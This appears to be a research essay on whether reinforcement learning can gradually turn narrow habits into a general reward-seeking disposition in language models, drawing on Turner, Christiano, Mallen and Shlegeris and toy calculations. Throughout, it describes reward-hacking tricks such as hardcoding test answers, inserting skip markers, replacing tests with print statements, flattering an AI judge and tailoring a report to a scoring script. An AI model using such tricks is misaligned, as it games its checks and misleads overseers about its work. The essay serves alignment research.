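# Whether reward-seeking can be built up gradually from habits that only correlate with reward

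## What is reward-seeking, and what would it be built from?

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system acts, gets a score for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and so becomes able to imitate many kinds of writing. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model toward whatever scores well.

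The *reward* is a numerical score that the training process assigns to the model's behavior and uses to update the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The *grader* is whatever produces the reward. It can be a human rater, a checking script, a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code returns the right results) or a reward model (a second neural network that scores responses).

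Reward-seeking is a disposition to choose actions, across many settings, because of what the model believes the grader rewards. A model may also learn to score well without this disposition, by picking up good working habits. Researchers disagree about whether training can gradually build reward-seeking out of narrow habits that only correlate with reward, and much of the disagreement is about how reward changes a model.

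### The policy-gradient update

The standard methods for language models belong to a family called policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model, seen as a rule for choosing actions). One round of training runs like this:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The weights fix a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.
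2. The grader scores the finished response.
3. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the response's log-probability. This is the direction in which to nudge the weights to make that same response more likely.
4. The algorithm multiplies that direction by the reward, averages over many responses, and moves the weights a small step along the average.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the compact form:

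$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\,R(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, Δθ for the change in them, x for a prompt from the training set, y for the model's response, π_θ(y|x) for the probability of that response, and R(x,y) for the reward. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the average over prompts and responses. The change in the weights is therefore proportional to the average of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. That average equals the gradient of the expected reward, so the step points toward higher expected reward.

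Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows where the logarithm comes from. For one prompt, expected reward is the sum of π(y|x)R(x,y) over all possible responses. Its gradient is the sum of R∇π. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, this sum is the average of R∇log π over responses, weighted by how often the model gives them. There are too many possible responses to list, but sampling a few from the model gives an estimate of the average, and only those sampled responses enter it.

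Raw rewards make updates noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline, often the average reward for the same prompt. A suitable baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, but each response now becomes more or less likely depending on whether it scored above or below the baseline. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and many current algorithms, as Lambert notes, apply the same score to every token. Others train an extra network to estimate a separate value for each token. When all tokens share a score, a lucky guess, a useful check and a pointless remark in the same high-scoring response all become a little more likely.

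### A coding agent and its habits

The running example comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025). A coding agent (a language model that can open files, write programs and run them) trains on a long series of programming problems. Its reward on each problem is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model.

The reward model is trained on people's preferences. Lambert explains that raters usually see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a score r so that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A one-point lead corresponds to about a 73% chance of being preferred. The score therefore tracks which answers people choose, and they can choose a wrong answer that looks right over a correct one.

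Now suppose the agent makes four attempts at a problem with eight tests. The numbers are invented.

| Attempt | First step | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens the test file | 8 | 1 | 9 | +3 |
| B | Reads the specification | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| C | Opens the test file | 6 | 1 | 7 | +1 |
| D | Starts writing code | 2 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

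The update makes the tokens that open the test file more likely, with weight 3 from attempt A and weight 1 from attempt C. If attempt A also contained a joke in a code comment, the update makes the joke's tokens more likely too, with the same weight of 3. Over thousands of problems, the effects on jokes should roughly cancel out, because jokes turn up in bad attempts as often as in good ones. Opening the test file keeps turning up in good attempts, so it becomes a habit.

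The calculation is the same whatever the agent's reason for opening the file. It may have been copying careful programmers from its pretraining text, looking for a clearer statement of the problem, or looking for whatever would decide its score. In the formula, reward multiplies the update, and the agent doesn't need to see the reward.

A learned, context-bound rule of this kind is a *heuristic*. The coding agent could pick up several:

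- **Reading the tests first.** This is often good engineering practice, and it also shows the agent exactly what the grader checks.
- **Writing what a rater likes.** A confident summary and tidy comments can raise the reward-model score without improving the program.
- **Pushing up a displayed metric.** If the environment prints a speed figure or a percentage of code covered by tests, the agent may learn to raise the figure by whatever means are cheapest.
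- **Special-casing a known input.** If a test checks that the program returns 144 when given 12, the agent can add a line that returns 144 for 12 and leave the general problem unsolved.

Researchers have catalogued many such tricks outside coding too. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on reading a model's internal states, uses 100 pairs of responses from the School of Reward Hacks dataset. In each pair, one response games a stated metric and the other does the task properly. The pairs cover 33 methods of cheating, including keyword stuffing, padded lists, fabricated citations and sentences addressed to the judge. In one example, a language model will rate an explanation of photosynthesis for clarity, and the explanation includes a sentence praising its own "straightforward language and clear structure".

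No single habit on the list earns all the available reward. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that an agent that cares only about passing correct tests will lose points wherever a test is mistaken, and will lose more if it neglects the reward model. An agent can still reach a top score with a set of separate habits for the tests, the mistaken tests and the reward model that share no common aim. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a set a kludge; a plainer name is *bundle of heuristics*.

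### Reward hacking is a behavior, reward-seeking a reason

An *exploit* is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. *Reward hacking*, which some writers call specification gaming, is behavior that uses exploits, whatever motivates it. Reward-seeking concerns the reason behind an action. Reward hacking and reward-seeking often appear together, so they are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

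A coding agent can reward hack without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that always adds an instruction to skip a test when the test is difficult. The model can do this by following the rule "hard test, so insert the skip marker", with no idea that anyone is scoring it. The game-playing program in a well-known older case didn't need that idea either when it circled a lagoon hitting targets for points and never finished the boat race. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise says that an agent that hardcodes answers to faulty tests by rote is reward hacking, but that this alone does not make it a reward-seeker.

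The agent can also seek reward without hacking. If it believes that the grader runs thorough hidden tests and penalizes every shortcut, it writes honest, general code because it expects that to score well. Its code may be identical to that of an agent that wants the program to work, and a reviewer could read all of it and find nothing wrong.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that people use "reward hacking" both for gaming a task and for exploiting a badly specified reward during training, and that seeing the first does not establish the second. A model might cheat at a task because training rewarded cheating. It might also cheat because training made it eager to satisfy people, even if the training conversations offered nothing to cheat at. The essay calls this second explanation speculative, but because it is possible, cheating alone does not show that a model wants reward.

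### Three definitions of a reward-seeker

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed a behavioral definition in 2022. Under it, a model is a reward-seeker if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. Given a choice between a broken program that passes the tests and a working one that fails them, a reward-seeking coding agent would take the broken one, and it would make the same kind of choice across many situations. This definition does not require the model to have an internal concept of reward. It is also strict, because a model must be willing to give up completing the task to qualify.

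*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking causally. It is the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. The researchers measure it by changing those beliefs and observing how the behavior changes. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of OpenAI's o3 model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

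Under the causal definition, reward-seeking comes in degrees and can vary with context. A model might follow simple habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat but reason about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

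*Physics of RL* (2026), an essay that builds a mathematical toy model of the problem, defines a reward-seeker more loosely, as an AI that habitually reasons about getting reward across a set of training environments and acts accordingly. By contrast, an AI that has memorized a table of good actions for every environment scores perfectly with no concept of reward. This definition suits a simple model of training because each attempt can be classified by whether it involved reasoning about reward. Researchers can also read this kind of reasoning in transcripts. In some that OpenAI has published, a model's reasoning includes speculation about whether "the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability", followed by guesses about what the training environment checks.

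The definitions disagree on fairly ordinary cases. An agent might have an ingrained reflex to make tests pass, so broad that it always puts the score ahead of the task when the two conflict, without representing a grader at all. That agent is a reward-seeker under Turner's definition but not under the causal one. Another agent might switch from single to double quotation marks when it learns that the grader prefers them, but never submit a broken program. It shows some reward-seeking in the causal sense and none in Turner's. Anyone who looks for the habit of reasoning in transcripts will miss an agent that acts on its beliefs about the grader without ever writing them down.

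Reasoning about a grader is not enough to make a model reward-seeking either. *Metagaming* means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model that does this may work out what the grader rewards and still do what the user asked. Højmark and colleagues add that a model's stated reasoning often doesn't match what it then does.

From here on, *reward-seeking* means choosing actions because of what the model believes the grader rewards, and doing so across many settings. This adds breadth to the causal meaning, because an agent that consults its beliefs about the grader only when it sees a Python test file has something that looks more like one of the fragments than the full disposition.

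### The two hypotheses

AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several possible outcomes for a future model. In one, the model's goal is to score highly or be reinforced. In another, it acquires goals that correlated with reward during training but do not maximize reward in new settings. The dispute here is about how training could produce the first outcome.

According to the *exploration argument*, training cannot produce reward-seeking unless reward-directed thinking first occurs and is then reinforced. The coding agent would have to sample a thought such as "the grader will probably check this, so I should do that", act on it, and score better for it. If such thoughts never arise, the update cannot strengthen them, and the agent keeps its bundle of habits. Turner made an influential early case for this kind of doubt.

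The rival hypothesis, *gradual assembly*, is that reward strengthens several habits separately (reading the tests, pleasing the rater, raising the metric), each because it earns reward in its own setting. The habits would then combine into a general disposition to find out what the grader rewards and produce it. The full disposition wouldn't have to appear in any single attempt before this process could start.

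Both sides can accept the policy-gradient formula. They disagree about whether a habit that involves no thought of reward can be a step toward a disposition that involves thinking about reward.

### What would carry over to a new situation

A well-tuned bundle of habits and a reward-seeker may behave identically on the training problems, but a reward-seeker's general drive also applies in situations that no trained habit covers. Suppose the coding agent has to report on whether a medical device is safe, with no test file but an unfamiliar scoring script in a neighboring folder. An agent with only the bundle can't use its habit of opening the test file. It may still write in the confident tone that raters liked, but it has no trained habit for dealing with the script. A reward-seeker could work out that the script determines the score, read it, and shape the report to fit, even if nothing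 like that ever happened in training.

This distinction affects how a developer should respond to a hack. If the model has only a bundle of habits, hiding the test files or penalizing the skip marker may remove the bad one. Højmark and colleagues argue that the same penalty may teach a reward-seeker only that this trick no longer earns reward, leaving its underlying preferences in place. Good results on a safety evaluation would also be weaker evidence that a reward-seeker is safe, because a model that aims at the grader's judgment has reason to do well whenever it thinks a grader is present.

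A collection of habits can still do harm in a new setting, because a trick such as special-casing inputs is harmful wherever the agent uses it. But Redwood Research suspects that agents relying on rote tricks are less dangerous than those with a broad aim, because they are less ambitious and behave less coherently in unfamiliar circumstances. It is harder to say how a reward-seeker would act without a grader. It might treat every task as if it were still in training, or it might have no goal left to pursue.

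## Must a model already think about reward before training can reinforce it?

Turner's strict definition of a reward-seeker comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), where he argued that reinforcement learning probably won't produce one. His reason was that reward changes a model only through what the model is already doing. He was objecting to an assumption many people held at the time, that a method designed to maximize reward would produce a model that seeks reward. He later made explicit that he had policy-gradient methods in mind.

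### Turner's argument

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts a piece of trash in a can. The button press supplies the reward. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. An update works on the computations that led to the action. The reward sets the size of the change and has no content of its own to add.
2. While the robot is clearing up, its network represents the room: where the trash is, where the can is, how to grip things. It has no reason to represent the number in a computer's memory that records the reward.
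3. The updates therefore strengthen rules about trash, such as "if something in the middle of the view looks like trash, grab it".
4. Later the robot may become clever enough to learn that the button causes the updates. Its decisions still come from the trash rules, and these give it no reason to press the button.

Turner described a way reward-seeking could arise. If someone eats pizza while thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward strengthens that thought along with their other thoughts, and they may gradually come to act for the sake of reward. If they were thinking about friends and the walk to the shop, the reward strengthens those thoughts instead.

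The first version of the essay concluded without qualification that agents that "don't think about reward before getting reward" won't become reward optimizers, because there will be no reward-directed computations for training to reinforce. Turner later replaced that sentence. He acknowledged that training could create a new motive by connecting a prediction of reward to an action, but he called this only one of the directions that learning might take. He still thought the most direct route to becoming a reward optimizer was for an agent to already make some decisions for the sake of reward.

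"Reward is not the optimization target" addresses why an agent early in training wouldn't simply think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, do it". Suppose a robot is being trained to put trash away in a room with blue walls. Nobody expects it to think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, do it" and end up fixated on blue walls, so why expect the thought about reward?

This argument seems right about which thoughts turn up in an untrained network, but weaker about what training does next. The wall is blue whether the robot succeeds or fails, so thoughts about it would turn up in good and bad attempts alike, and their effects would cancel out, as with the coding agent's jokes. An accurate thought about what earns reward would turn up more often in the good attempts, so the update would favor it.

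Turner conceded in a footnote that training can create something new, since it turns randomly initialized networks into image classifiers. But he claimed that each change is small and depends on the weights in use at the time. In his example, someone who already runs from wolves and then meets a frightening bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general, because they already have most of the concept.

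### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a model understands its situation well, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outscore a policy like "try to complete the task". Because training moves toward whatever scores better, he expected it to favor choosing actions by expected reward over time. He added that the same argument would apply to "little fragments of policies" instead of whole ones.

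He also thought that Turner's reasoning would rule out things that plainly happen. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, learned from text by gradient descent, which nudges a network's weights in whatever direction improves the result. Early in training, it presumably tracked little more than which words occur together. If gradient descent can't find a kind of thinking that a network isn't already doing, it's hard to see how GPT-3 ever started to use the meanings of words.

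Turner's point may have been about exploration, meaning which actions an agent happens to try. Christiano doubted that the argument would work even then. Unless the grader is perfect, completing the task and earning reward will sometimes differ even in ordinary attempts, so an agent can encounter the difference without finding a reward button. The coding agent encounters it whenever a test is wrong. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, made the same point about models that learn from human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

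Christiano granted that none of this is a theorem. Turner replied that a higher score is a reason to expect an outcome but doesn't explain how training would produce it. He noted that evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Steve Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, added that other pressures in training can favor a policy even when another policy scores slightly better.

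### Do exact gradients make the difference?

Turner's answer about GPT-3 was that supervised learning supplies exact gradients toward the right output, because the training data contain that output. Reinforcement learning only has scores for what the agent did.

The difference is real, and it is easy to calculate for a single choice of token. Let π_v be the model's probability for token v, and let z_v be the raw score that the network gives v before converting scores into probabilities. If v is the right answer, a supervised update pushes z_v up in proportion to 1 − π_v. The average policy-gradient push is

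$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] \;\propto\; \pi_v\,(R_v - \bar{R})$$

where R_v is the reward for choosing v and R̄ is the model's average reward. Suppose the right token has a probability of one in a thousand and earns a reward of 1, while every other token earns 0. The supervised push is 0.999. The policy-gradient push averages about 0.001, and it comes unevenly: nothing happens on most tries, then a large push about once in a thousand. If training ends before the model samples the token, the push never comes.

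So Turner is right about outputs, but Christiano's example concerned something inside the network. GPT-3's training examples specified the next word, not how to represent a word's meaning. The gradient passed back through the network and strengthened whatever internal features had helped to predict that word. A policy gradient works the same way, except that it starts from an action the model sampled. Hidden features can therefore grow under either method without first appearing as outputs. Written reasoning is different because the model samples it token by token, so a sentence about the grader has to appear before training can directly reinforce it.

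Turner more or less accepted this. He said one could equally ask why reinforcement learning ever teaches anything, and he revised the essay to say that his emphasis on reinforcing earlier computations had been "imprecise/wrong for reasons like this".

He still made a narrower argument, using the example of an agent that earns reward for getting out of mazes. Training strengthens "go right" when there is an exit on the right but not when there is a wall, so the network has to tell exits from walls. Nothing similar forces it to represent the memory location that stores the reward.

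That reasoning works for mazes, where reaching the exit and earning reward always coincide, but it counts against Turner's view in the case of the coding agent. When a test is mistaken, high-scoring attempts match the test file and low-scoring ones don't, so the same reasoning predicts that the network will learn to represent what the test expects. The strength of this pressure depends on how often the grader and the task disagree, and on whether the model can see any sign of the disagreement.

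Turner's further defense was that a clever agent can steer its own exploration. An agent that likes raspberries might know that a very rewarding blueberry lies at the end of a maze. If it also knows that eating the blueberry would train it to want blueberries, it may stay out of the maze and never get the experience that would change it. Byrnes compared this to people who avoid addictive drugs. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict the update can also predict the reward, and would normally go and get it. Either way, such an agent is reasoning about its own training, so it can't also be the robot of the original argument, whose network represents only trash.

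### What happens to behavior the model never tries

Other commenters on *Reward is not the optimization target* argued over whether training can push a model to seek reward before it has tried doing so. Wei Dai imagined an agent that sees its reward as a number among its inputs, becomes curious, and asks itself whether raising it would be good. Even if the agent answers "bad", Dai suggested, a small change that made it answer "good" would raise its expected reward, so there is a gradient in that direction. Quintin Pope disagreed, saying the algorithm has no such gradient to follow if the agent never tries answering "good". Oliver Sourbut thought Pope was right that training can't reinforce an untried action, "except as a side effect of generalisation by function approximation".

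That exception covers every neural network. Suppose a policy-gradient update with step size η follows response y to prompt x, whose reward minus the average is A. To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other behavior b, in some other situation x′, then changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(b \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x')$$

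Rewarding y can change the probability of b even if the model never samples b. The product of the gradients for y and b measures how far they depend on the same weights in the same direction. Rewarding y makes b more likely if this product is positive and less likely if it is negative. Tomihari (2026) proves a token-by-token version of this result in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*.

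For a lookup table with separate entries for every situation, the product is zero whenever x and x′ differ. Within one situation, the probabilities must sum to one, so untried actions only gain the probability that the tried action loses, or lose what it gains. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) analyzes these changes for sampled and unsampled tokens. The exploration argument would be close to a proof if language models were lookup tables.

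A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of shared weights. Suppose a network has a feature, with activity g, that represents what the scoring material in its input requires, and a single weight w sets how much this feature influences the agent's choices. On a programming task with a mistaken test, the agent either matches the test or follows the specification, and matching earns one extra point. If the log-odds of matching are wg and the probability of matching is p, the average gradient on w is p(1 − p)g.

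If w starts at 0, the agent matches the test half the time by chance. With g at only 0.2, the push is 0.05. With a step size of 1, w reaches 2 after about forty updates.

The agent is now asked to write the report on the medical device, with a scoring script in the next folder. It has never tailored a report to a script. Let the log-odds of doing so be w − 6, because the feature is fully active here but the agent has a strong habit of ignoring such files. The programming tasks have raised the log-odds from −6 to −4, and so the probability from about one in 400 attempts to one in 56. If training includes tasks like this one, the agent will soon try it, and direct credit can then reinforce it.

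The example depends on its assumption that the two tasks share weights. If they used separate weights, nothing would carry over. And if g were exactly 0 on the programming task, the push would be 0 and w would never move.

In real networks, the internal features for different inputs overlap a great deal. Tomihari compared the internal feature vectors of unrelated prompts and responses in two models of about three billion weights. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 in one and 0.66 in the other, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. But another result in the paper suggests that much of this overlap is crude. When feature vectors all point roughly the same way, their similarity mainly raises the probability of the token the model sampled, whatever the context. This makes the model more confident, but turning a habit about test files into a general concern with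 graders would need a more specific kind of overlap.

### Two meanings of "already exist"

The claim that reward-directed thinking must exist before training can reinforce it has two meanings, and people on both sides of the debate have switched between them.

On the *complete-thought reading*, the model must at some point sample a whole line of reward-directed reasoning and act on it. Turner's original sentence comes close to this. On the *active-feature reading*, some feature that carries information about the grader must be at least slightly active when the model acts and able to influence what it does. In the toy example, this means g can't be zero.

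Reward-seeking can be built up gradually only if the complete-thought reading is false and the active-feature condition holds. The condition is easy to meet for a coding agent that has just opened a test file, because the file's contents are in its input, but much harder for a trash robot that has never seen the button.

A simple network can satisfy the active-feature condition without ever having had a complete thought about reward. For example, a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can start from random weights and repeatedly choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The network receives each reward as an input, and the rewarded lever changes every so often. After enough policy-gradient training across many such rounds, the network can adapt to a change even when its weights are frozen. It tries the old lever a few times, gets nothing,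 and switches. Before training, it had no strategy for tracking rewards, and the reward input only slightly altered its random activity. The trained network can only handle levers, so it is far from seeking reward across many settings. Still, policy-gradient training built a rule for finding the rewarded lever, even though the early attempts contained no finished version of that rule.

Evidence from large language models gives less support to the idea that training can assemble new abilities. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, sampling up to thousands of answers per question. In six comparisons, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones the original had failed to solve. For a smaller model, the share was 10%, but the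 researchers sampled only 256 answers per question there, so they would have missed more of what the original could do. On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised success on a single try from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 tries the original model solved every question too.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Training can amplify even a line of reasoning that appears once in a thousand attempts, so the complete thought could be very rare at first and still satisfy the exploration argument. These results come from math and logic problems, however, and may not carry over to acquiring a motive.

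A model can learn to combine skills without starting with the finished combination, but it does seem to need practice at combining them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model learned component skills from examples and then practiced combining them under reinforcement learning. It scored 36.93% on a zero-shot test of new combinations, against 10.46% for a model that had only imitated worked examples of combined tasks. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), rewarding separate skills often improved those skills but didn't reliably help with tasks that required several at once.

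*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar limit. The researchers removed a third of the component skills from reinforcement learning, then added them back in different forms. Practicing the missing skills one at a time barely improved performance on longer combinations, but practicing them in combination restored much of what was lost. If motives behave like these skills, rewarding a model for reading tests in one environment and pleasing raters in another may leave it with two separate habits. Building reward-seeking gradually would then require environments that reward using both together.

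### What Turner withdrew

In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws part of his earlier case. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a model's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, when the model wouldn't yet know about reward. That reasoning fits a robot that learns everything from scratch. It also seems to fit people, who come to care about their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system.

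Turner's 2022 argument doesn't fit language models well, because a language model has already learned about rewards, graders and reward-chasing machines before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore have reward-directed thoughts from the start, and training can reinforce them. Turner writes that he didn't yet understand language models deeply in 2022, though his essay did say he hadn't analyzed what pretraining would change. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, partly because models learn about reward in pretraining and partly because a model may act out the stereotype, common in its training text, that smart AIs always pursue reward.

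He still holds that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition produce reward-seekers, and he has published predictions that ordinary training won't produce one in his strict sense. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead the company's model Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence about tampering but much weaker evidence about the broader disposition at issue here, because a model can choose its actions based on what the grader rewards without tampering with how the score is computed.

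Readers of the later essay disagreed in similar ways. One thought that a model in a commercial training pipeline would find it very difficult to stumble on a way to overwrite its own reward. Another found it plausible that models would come to care about literal reward, much as people become addicted to drugs. A third had the impression that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", where "task" means something closer to reward than to what people intended and can include tampering with the testing code.

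For language models, then, the exploration argument no longer gives much reason to expect that reward-directed thoughts will be absent. This gives only limited support to gradual assembly, because reward-seeking could also develop more directly. A model could sample the complete thought, score better because of it, and then have it more often. Finding a reward-seeking language model therefore wouldn't show how it developed. Developers would need training records that show whether narrow habits grew and spread before any explicit reasoning about reward appeared.

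Another of Turner's points from 2022 still holds after the revision. In the comment thread, Matthew "Vaniver" Gray had argued that if a network contains anything that controls how strongly it pursues reward, the gradient will strengthen that pursuit. Turner answered that simpler habits, learned earlier, may already earn all the reward that the stronger pursuit would bring. An agent that grabs every lollipop it sees already collects the reward for lollipops, so wanting the reward as well doesn't raise its score. Similarly, if a pretrained coding agent already earns full marks by opening the test file, attempts that include a thought about the grader score no higher than the rest. Their reward minus the average is zero, so the update doesn't favor the thought. The thought can become more common only through tasks where it earns more reward than the existing habits do, and Turner accepted even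 in 2022 that a broad enough curriculum might include such tasks.

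## How could separately rewarded habits join into one disposition?

The gradual route starts from habits like the coding agent's, none of which involves thinking about reward. It has four steps, and each depends on conditions that may not hold in a given training run.

1. A habit pays in one environment, as opening the test file does on programming problems. The agent must sometimes do this without being taught to, and the attempts in which it does must beat the others.
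2. Other habits pay elsewhere, and they draw on a common feature. Reading the tests, pleasing the rater and pushing up a speed figure all go better if the network represents, however faintly, an answer to the question "what will the grader check here?" The same weights have to carry that information in each setting.
3. Each success strengthens the feature's influence on what the agent does. This requires that attempts in which the feature had more influence score better, on average, than attempts in which it had less.
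4. The feature starts to steer behavior where no specific habit exists, as in the report on the medical device. It must be active in the new situation, and the agent must be able to work out which actions suit it.

An agent that completed all four steps would be a reward-seeker. Explicit reasoning about reward might appear late, as a description of a tendency the agent already had, or might never appear.

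### Every stage has to pay

The most demanding condition is that each intermediate stage must earn more reward than the one before. A policy-gradient update cannot preserve a partly formed disposition just because the finished one would be valuable. Natural selection has the same restriction. The one exception is that, because behaviors share weights, reinforcing one behavior can also strengthen a tendency that earns nothing.

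In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed this condition in a single exploit. They trained two small language models, with three and four billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. Both models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test.

From the first training steps, both models rewrote the test function in a large share of their attempts. Most of these rewrites put in new tests that the model's own program failed, so they earned little reward. After about ten steps, both models had largely gone back to trying to solve the problems, though they seldom succeeded. After about step 25, they began rewriting the test function again, this time replacing the tests with print statements, which cannot fail, and this version became dominant. The pattern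 appeared with five random seeds for each model.

The failed rewrites were closer to the final exploit than honest solving was, but training discarded them because they earned no reward. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models something about what passes, and that this made the better exploit possible. If so, one stage would have prepared the models for the next. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the print version was present at a low rate from the start and simply became more common, as we would expect from the exploration argument.

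### Why imperfect aims can pay

An intermediate stage can earn reward without aiming at it. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris state the principle as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". They call any computation that influences the agent's actions a cognitive pattern. A pattern has more influence the more it changes the probabilities of actions and the more contexts it does this in. A pattern is selected when training increases this influence. Passed tests, a rater's approval and a displayed speed figure all tend to rise with reward, so a pattern that pursues any of them tends to gain influence.

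However, a motive's target must stay correlated with reward when the agent pursues it. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If the best way to get one is to pass the tests, doing so also raises the reward used for training, which strengthens the motive. If the agent can edit the log directly, it can raise the logged number without raising the training reward, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. Whether training favors this motive therefore depends on what the agent can do.

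A narrow habit could broaden in steps, because each broader version can earn reward that the previous one misses. "Open the test file" fails when a task has no test file. "Find the tests, wherever they are" works on more tasks but fails when a written rubric determines the score. "Find out what the grader checks" works for both tests and rubrics.

Mallen and Shlegeris argue that new environments add to this pressure. When an agent has no habit that fits a new environment but can tell which actions would score well, training strengthens whatever general pattern led it to those actions. They compare this to how language models learn general regularities of text because these help with many passages, while a memorized passage helps with only one. But they say a single disposition might not form if developers use only a few kinds of grader, because a separate motive for each kind would then earn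 nearly all the reward.

### A toy calculation with a shared weight

How much of a habit carries over to a new environment depends on how training divides the change between local and shared weights. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let the log-odds of grader-directed behavior in environment i be

$$\ell_i = -4 + w_i + a\,s$$

Here w_i is a local weight that applies only in environment i, s is a weight shared by all environments, and a is how active the shared feature is. Both weights start at zero, so the agent initially shows the behavior about 2% of the time.

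Suppose N environments all reward the behavior and push equally hard on its log-odds. Call the total push from each environment G. It raises that environment's local weight by G. It raises the shared weight by only aG, because the gradient on a weight is proportional to the activity passing through it. But all N environments push on the shared weight, so s rises by NaG. Multiplying by a again gives the shared weight's effect on behavior, and the log-odds in each training environment rise by

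$$G + N a^2 G$$

The shared part therefore supplies a fraction Na²/(Na² + 1) of what the agent learned. If training continues until the log-odds reach +4, they have risen by 8 in total, and the agent shows the behavior 98% of the time. In an environment the agent has never seen, the local weight is still zero, so only the shared part raises the log-odds.

| Feature activity a | Training environments N | Shared part of the change | Behavior in an unseen environment |
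|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 8% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 900 | 90% | 96% |

These four agents behave identically on their training tasks. The third has learned nine local habits and almost nothing general. Because *a* is squared, a feature one-tenth as active needs a hundred times as many environments to carry over equally well. This is a serious obstacle to gradual assembly if the habits share only a weakly active feature for "someone will check this".

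One factor of *a* comes from learning and the other from use, and the two can differ. For the third agent, the feature could be faint in all nine training environments but fully active in the new one, because the scoring script is in plain view there. The shared weight has grown to 6.6, so the log-odds in the new environment are 2.6 and the agent shows the behavior 93% of the time. This agent would look like a reward-seeker wherever the grader was obvious and like a bundle of habits in most other new environments.

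The calculation also holds the feature fixed, but real networks learn features as well as how to use them. Suppose a is itself a weight, shared by all environments, that starts at 0.1. The push on a is proportional to s and the push on s is proportional to a, so each makes the other grow faster. With nine environments, the shared part now supplies 94% of the change by the end of training, and the agent shows the behavior in an unseen environment 97% of the time instead of 3%.

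That result depends on the agent using the same detector for the feature in the new environment. If it has to learn a separate detector for each environment, the one for the new environment is still at 0.1, and the agent shows the behavior there about 3% of the time, as before.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) works out a more careful version of this mathematics for a class of simplified networks. Each network receives data from one of M sources and produces a result at one of M outputs, so there are M² possible tasks. All tasks share the middle layer, but each source and each output has its own weights. A weight that serves more tasks learns faster because more of them update it. When shared and separate pathways can both solve the tasks, the shared ones reduce the error first and leave the others little to learn. In simulations, the network reliably learned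 shared pathways once training covered about 40% of the combinations of source and output, and it could then handle combinations it had never practiced. Tests on handwritten digits and small photographs gave a similar figure.

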